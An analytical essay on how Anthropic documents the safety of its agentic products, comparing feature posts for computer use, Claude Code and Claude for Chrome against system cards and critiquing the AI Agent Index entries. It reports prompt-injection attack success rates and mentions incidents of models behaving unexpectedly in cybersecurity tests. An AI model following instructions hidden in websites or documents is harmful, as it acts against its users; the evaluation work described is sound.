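Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026. Version 3.0 centers on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers from Anthropic's models.

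Anthropic can use a Risk Report to change its published view of a risk between model releases. In the August 2026 report, it raised its estimate of alignment risk, the risk that a model acts in ways the company did not intend, from "very low" to "low", citing recently disclosed incidents involving models' behaviour during cybersecurity tests. It then applied the new estimate to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, released in September and October. The 2024 policy tied the promised summaries to model deployments. The newer format is better suited to agents, because Anthropic learned much of what it knows about Claude Code and the Chrome extension only after releasing them.

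However, Anthropic does not seem to have started assessing products separately. Its Transparency Hub summaries of October 2026 still organise assessments by model, and the RSP evaluations cover alignment risk, AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also still relies on comparisons between models, much as it did under the old triggers. For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 is less capable than Claude Opus 5.5 on most tests, so Anthropic applied its conclusions about Opus 5.5 and the higher risk thresholds to Sonnet 5.5.

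Anthropic reports results about agents under "Agentic Safety", separately from the RSP evaluations. Unless it notes otherwise, it tests the model without the extra safeguards in its products. Anthropic describes Claude Haiku 5.5 as built for browser use, among other things. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against this model 24.4% of the time when it operated a computer through its screen, but only 0.2% of the time when it was coding. For someone using the model in the Chrome extension, these figures show that it is more vulnerable in screen-based work, but not how much the extension's own safeguards reduce that risk.

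## How do the feature documents compare with a system card?

Anthropic's 2025 system cards are a fair standard for its feature documents because they show what the company was already willing to publish about a release. By that standard, the computer use addendum and the Chrome pilot post each contain about half of the expected information, but they cover different halves. Claude Code's launch material contains very little of it.

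### A checklist from the 2025 cards

Some parts of a system card belong only to the model. In the card for Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, Anthropic assessed the model's alignment and welfare. Leaving such parts aside, the cards contain nine kinds of information that would be useful for any agentic feature:

1. The version tested. Attack rates for two Claude models in the same test can differ widely, so a rate without a model name is of little use.
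2. The threat model, meaning who might cause harm, how, and to whom.
3. The test design, including the number of cases, the attempts allowed in each and how the testers judged success.
4. Results with and without safeguards, which show how much protection a user loses if a safeguard fails.
5. Error rates, such as how often a classifier stops harmless work.
6. Outside testing, with the testers' names and what they examined.
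7. The risk that remains with the safeguards on.
8. The release decision. In a summary of its Claude 4 results, Anthropic recorded which safeguards it had chosen for each model: ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 and ASL-2 for Claude Sonnet 4.
9. Fixed text and a change log. In the log for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic recorded changes on 5 December 2025 as small as deleting a doubled "of". On the same day it added a paragraph clarifying that it had not trained the model on its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

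No card has all nine for every test. The May 2025 card has no false positive rate for prompt injection, and the February card doesn't name the outsiders who tested computer use. A system card would therefore not always have filled a gap in a feature document.

### The checklist applied

In this table, "yes" means Anthropic gave the information for the feature itself. "Partly" means Anthropic gave only some of the information, or gave it only for the underlying model. The Claude Code column covers the two launch posts and the technical documentation of the time, but not the system cards for the models released alongside Claude Code.

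| Item | Computer use addendum, October 2024 | Claude Code launch material, February and May 2025 | Chrome pilot post, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Yes: upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No: no safety test of Claude Code | No: model version missing |
| Threat model | Partly: four misuse risks and a discussion of catastrophic risk, but injection only by "a malicious user" | Partly: warnings about prompt injection, little about criminal users | Yes: third parties who hide instructions in websites, emails or documents |
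| Test design | Partly: full set-up for the ability test, little on the injection and misuse tests | No: no safety test | Partly: number of cases and the mode used, but not the attempts per case |
| Results with and without safeguards | No: no attack success rate | No: no attack success rate | Yes: 11.2% and 23.6% |
| Error rates | Partly: wrongful refusals in chat only | No: no figures for the permission system | No: no false positive rate |
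| Outside testing | Partly: named testers for the model, unnamed ones for computer use | No: no outside tester | No: no outside tester |
| Remaining risk | Partly: precautions against injection, but no estimate of the danger | Partly: a reminder that no system is immune | Yes: an attack rate with safeguards on, and kinds of site to avoid |
| Release decision | Yes: ASL-2, for computer use by name | No: aims of the preview, but no safety decision | Partly: reasons for a small pilot, but no target for widening it |
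| Fixed text and change log | Partly: a separate file with a dated notice in the main model card, but no log | No: web pages that Anthropic rewrote without a log | Partly: dated notes on availability, but none on the product's new name |

The items are not equally important, so counting the marks gives only a rough comparison. To judge whether a later version is safer, for example, a reader needs to know both the model and the attack success rate. Of these two, Anthropic gave only the model in the addendum and only the rate in the Chrome post.

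The mark for the addendum's release decision is generous. Anthropic classified computer use as ASL-2 because it found no indicators of catastrophic risk, and the system cards record the same kind of decision. Neither kind of document includes a decision on whether the risk of prompt injection was acceptable.

If the table included the system cards published with Claude Code's two launches, most of Claude Code's "no" marks would become "partly", since those cards cover coding tasks, attack rates and the models' ASL decisions. None would become "yes", because Anthropic didn't test the permission prompts that Claude Code's users relied on.

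### The 2025 AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026 by outside researchers Staufer, Feng and colleagues, compares the public documentation of 30 widely used agents, chosen from 95 candidates, as they stood on 31 December 2025. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, change things in its environment and handle varied tasks. It also had to be publicly available and ready to use, and either attract wide interest or come from a major developer. Claude Code qualified because it can do general work through code. Neither computer use nor Claude for Chrome has an entry of its own in this edition.

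Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, using only public information and without testing the agents. A second person reviewed every entry. The developers had four weeks to send corrections, but they made substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries. The correspondence was confidential, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic checked the entry for Claude Code.

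Anthropic compares well with other developers in these results. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. The developers Manus and Moonshot AI had information in just one.

The researchers also credited four agents with system cards of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use and Claude Code. A University of Cambridge press release about the Index, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, described these cards as formal safety documents "relating to the actual bots". But Anthropic had published no such card for Claude Code. Elsewhere in their paper, Staufer and colleagues described ChatGPT Agent as one of only two systems with a dedicated card, along with Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

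A third version of the claim fits Claude Code better. *Further Details*, a page on the AI Agent Index's website, credits the same four with disclosing "any agentic safety evaluations". Anthropic had published tests of its models using Claude Code's tools and instructions. Disclosing some tests of an agent requires much less than publishing a system card for it.

### Errors about Anthropic's agents

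The AI Agent Index entry for Claude Code relies on the Claude Opus 4.5 system card for outside tests, benchmark scores, risks and safety results, although the researchers' rule was to record facts about the agent and leave out features of the underlying model. Anthropic published the card in November 2025, six months after Claude Code's general release, so nobody could have used it to judge the product at launch.

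Staufer and colleagues are also inconsistent about outside testing. They name only three agents with documented third-party testing, but if 23 agents have no such information, seven should have it. Claude Code is not one of the three, yet its entry cites a Gray Swan benchmark from the Opus 4.5 card as third-party testing.

A more serious mistake for users is in the AI Agent Index's list of safeguards for Claude Code, which includes blocklists of high-risk websites and confirmation before purchases. These closely match the safeguards of Claude for Chrome and would be strange for a tool that edits files in a terminal. The researchers probably took the passage from a page about the browser product. A developer who trusted it might wrongly expect Claude Code to refuse to fetch a high-risk page.

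The entry also repeats Anthropic's old description of Claude Code's folder limit, because the Index is a snapshot and Anthropic corrected its own page later.

The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), has similar problems. It documents 67 systems as of the end of 2024, with 33 fields for each. When the researchers found no information for a field, they wrote "None" or "Unknown". The entry for computer use gives "Unknown" for controls and guardrails, although the addendum describes training against prompt injection and recommends four precautions. The researchers had evidently seen the addendum, since they cite it for the ASL-2 finding. They recorded the advice to use a virtual machine, but in a different field.

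Two other parts of that entry could mislead readers about how thoroughly computer use had been tested. The entry's only benchmark score is for repairing software, and it omits OSWorld, Anthropic's main test of computer use. It also lists the US and UK government tests under external red-teaming. Those tests did not cover computer use, but a reader could reasonably conclude that they did.

The researchers are responsible for some of these errors. The counts in the 2025 edition also vary between publications. The University of Cambridge reported 198 empty fields and five agents with known incidents, while the paper gives 227 and eight. But Anthropic made mistakes more likely by spreading the facts over so many pages. The researchers had weeks, a second reader for each entry and a standard form, and they still attributed one product's safeguards to another. An ordinary customer has much less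 chance of working out which safeguards belong to which product.

The August 2025 Chrome post included an attack result for computer use, in a chart that compared the extension with Anthropic's "older computer use capability". According to the caption, the new safeguards had brought the browser attack rate below that of computer use, so the rate for computer use was above 11.2% in that comparison. Developers using the feature would have wanted to know this, but they would have had to look for it in an announcement for a consumer browser extension.

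### The case for Anthropic's format

Anthropic had practical reasons not to write a separate card each time. Computer use and both Claude Code releases came with new models, so a separate card would have repeated much of the model's card. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent shows this overlap. According to Staufer and colleagues, it covers hallucinations, fairness and the risk of help with biological weapons, all of which depend heavily on the underlying model.

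Prompt injection also depends heavily on the model, because an attack succeeds only if the model follows the hidden instruction. When Anthropic trains a model to resist these attacks, every product that uses the model can benefit, including products built by other companies.

This argument is particularly strong for computer use, because outside developers built the finished products. Staufer and colleagues describe the same difficulty across the industry, where one company often controls only part of a finished agent. A product card for computer use could have covered Anthropic's reference implementation, but not the many systems that customers built.

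The argument is less convincing for Claude Code and Claude for Chrome, because Anthropic built the surrounding software as well as the model. In its November 2025 browser tests, improving the safeguards reduced the attack rate more than switching to a newer model did. Model training also would not fix a bug that lets a website send instructions as though the user had written them.

Blog posts are also quicker to read. Anthropic estimates that the Chrome post takes five minutes, which is about as long as most people will spend reading before they install an extension. Outsiders can respond quickly too. On launch day, Willison (2025) explained to his readers why he thought the 11.2% figure was far too high. The figure might have received less attention deep inside a long report.

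Posts are easy to follow up when the evidence changes. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep publishing its progress against prompt injection, partly "to help customers make informed deployment decisions". It did, but many of the later results appeared in system cards for new models, where a user of the browser extension might not think to look.

Speed and readability are good reasons to write a post, but they don't justify leaving out a system card, because Anthropic could publish both for a product, as it does when it releases a major model. The short post would be for customers, and the fuller document would be for people who need to check the evidence.

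### The case for a separate card

OpenAI showed that a developer could publish a system card for a single product when it released one for its browser agent, Operator, in January 2025, a month before the Claude Code preview.

The best reason for a product card is that someone has to test the safeguards outside the model, which in Claude Code include the trust check, the permission prompts and the sandbox. Anthropic's system cards cover at length whether Claude writes malware on request, but not how often a user notices a dangerous command. Anthropic published that result only in August 2026, after it had decided to make automatic approval the default. A product card for Claude Code's general release in May 2025 would have needed either a test of the prompts or an admission that Anthropic had no such test.

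Leon Staufer made a similar criticism of the industry when the Index came out. He told the University of Cambridge that behaviour that matters for safety comes from an agent's "planning, tools, memory, and policies" as well as its model. In the paper, Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone may give regulators and buyers false assurance. Anthropic's results support the warning. With a few instructions and reminders from Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 refused nearly all disguised malware requests, up from about half without them. A buyer who saw only one of these figures would not know how much the refusal rate depends on those additions.

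Another advantage of a system card is that its text stays fixed apart from logged changes. Anthropic logged even the removal of a doubled word from the Opus 4.5 card, but it changed its description of Claude Code's folder limit without logging the change. Anthropic added a dated update to the top of the launch post for computer use, but the update concerns the price of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The problem extends to test results. Anthropic gives an attack success rate of less than 0.08% on its help page for the browser extension. The company can replace that number at any time, and a customer who relied on it would need a saved copy to show what it had been. Web pages should change when a product does, but they should include a record of the old claims.

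A system card would also have given Anthropic a regular place to explain its release decisions. Anthropic explained the timing of the computer use release fairly well in the companion post, but the addendum gives only the ASL-2 finding. Anthropic widened access to Claude for Chrome in stages during 2025 without publishing the attack rate it would accept at each stage. In a release section, it would have had to explain why an attack rate of 11.2% was low enough for 1,000 people and 1.4% for every Max subscriber, or leave an obvious gap.

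Standard headings make omissions easier to see. A reader of a friendly announcement may not notice that the model version is missing, but would probably notice an empty box marked "model tested". Standard headings would also make it harder for Anthropic to publish its success against attacks without saying how often the safeguards blocked legitimate work.

Still, a document called a system card doesn't necessarily contain good evidence. The October 2024 addendum looks much more like a card than the Chrome post does, but the post has more useful results on prompt injection. Cards can also contain errors, as the correction to the impossible tasks showed. Running the right tests and reporting them clearly matters most, and a standard format mainly helps outsiders see when Anthropic hasn't done so.

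### A shorter product addendum

Of the three features, Claude for Chrome most needed a separate document, because it came without a new model, had its own safeguards and worked inside consumers' logged-in accounts. Claude Code came with system cards, but they left out some of its main protections. Computer use needed a new document least, because it already had an addendum. The most important omission from that addendum was an attack success rate, which would have taken a few lines.

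Anthropic could have met most of these needs with a product addendum of a few pages. It could identify the default model, list the safeguards that are on when a user installs the product, and report attack and error rates for that setup. It could also explain the release decision and refer readers to the model's system card for everything else, much as the addendum for Claude Opus 4.1 relies on the Claude 4 card.

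Testing the parts around a model would also fit Anthropic's idea of a card. In *Model reporting and information sharing*, written when Anthropic's most recent card was for Claude 2, the company promised cards only for model releases, but noted that they could include audits of "a system's components".

The main difficulty would be keeping the addendum current. Anthropic changed the models in the browser extension three times between September and November 2025, and each change could have made the attack rate out of date. Repeating every test each time might have been too slow. But Anthropic already recorded the changes in its release notes, so it could at least have added a dated line saying which results no longer applied to the default model.

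### Product cards by late 2026

Anthropic does not appear to have published a system card for any product by October 2026. In March 2025, Anthropic listed Claude Code and computer use under "Agents and tools" in its developer documentation, and the only cards in the same menu were for Claude 3 and Claude 3.7. In October 2025, after all three features had launched, Anthropic listed newer cards, but these were also for models, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The cards in a June 2026 menu were for models too, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

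Anthropic's model summaries on its Transparency Hub included some tests of models running in a product. Claude Haiku 5.5, for instance, refused 84.3% of harmful coding requests in Claude Code and helped with 98.9% of sensitive but permitted ones. But the summary doesn't also report results with the product's extra safeguards on.

Anthropic took the same approach with Claude Cowork, describing its risks in the January 2026 announcement that launched it as a research preview for Max subscribers. Anthropic warned about prompt injection and left users to choose which folders and outside connections Claude could see. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reported that a flaw in Claude Code had reappeared in Cowork, which Anthropic had built on the same foundations. A system card for the model would not normally cover such a flaw, even though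 the flaw can affect several products at once.
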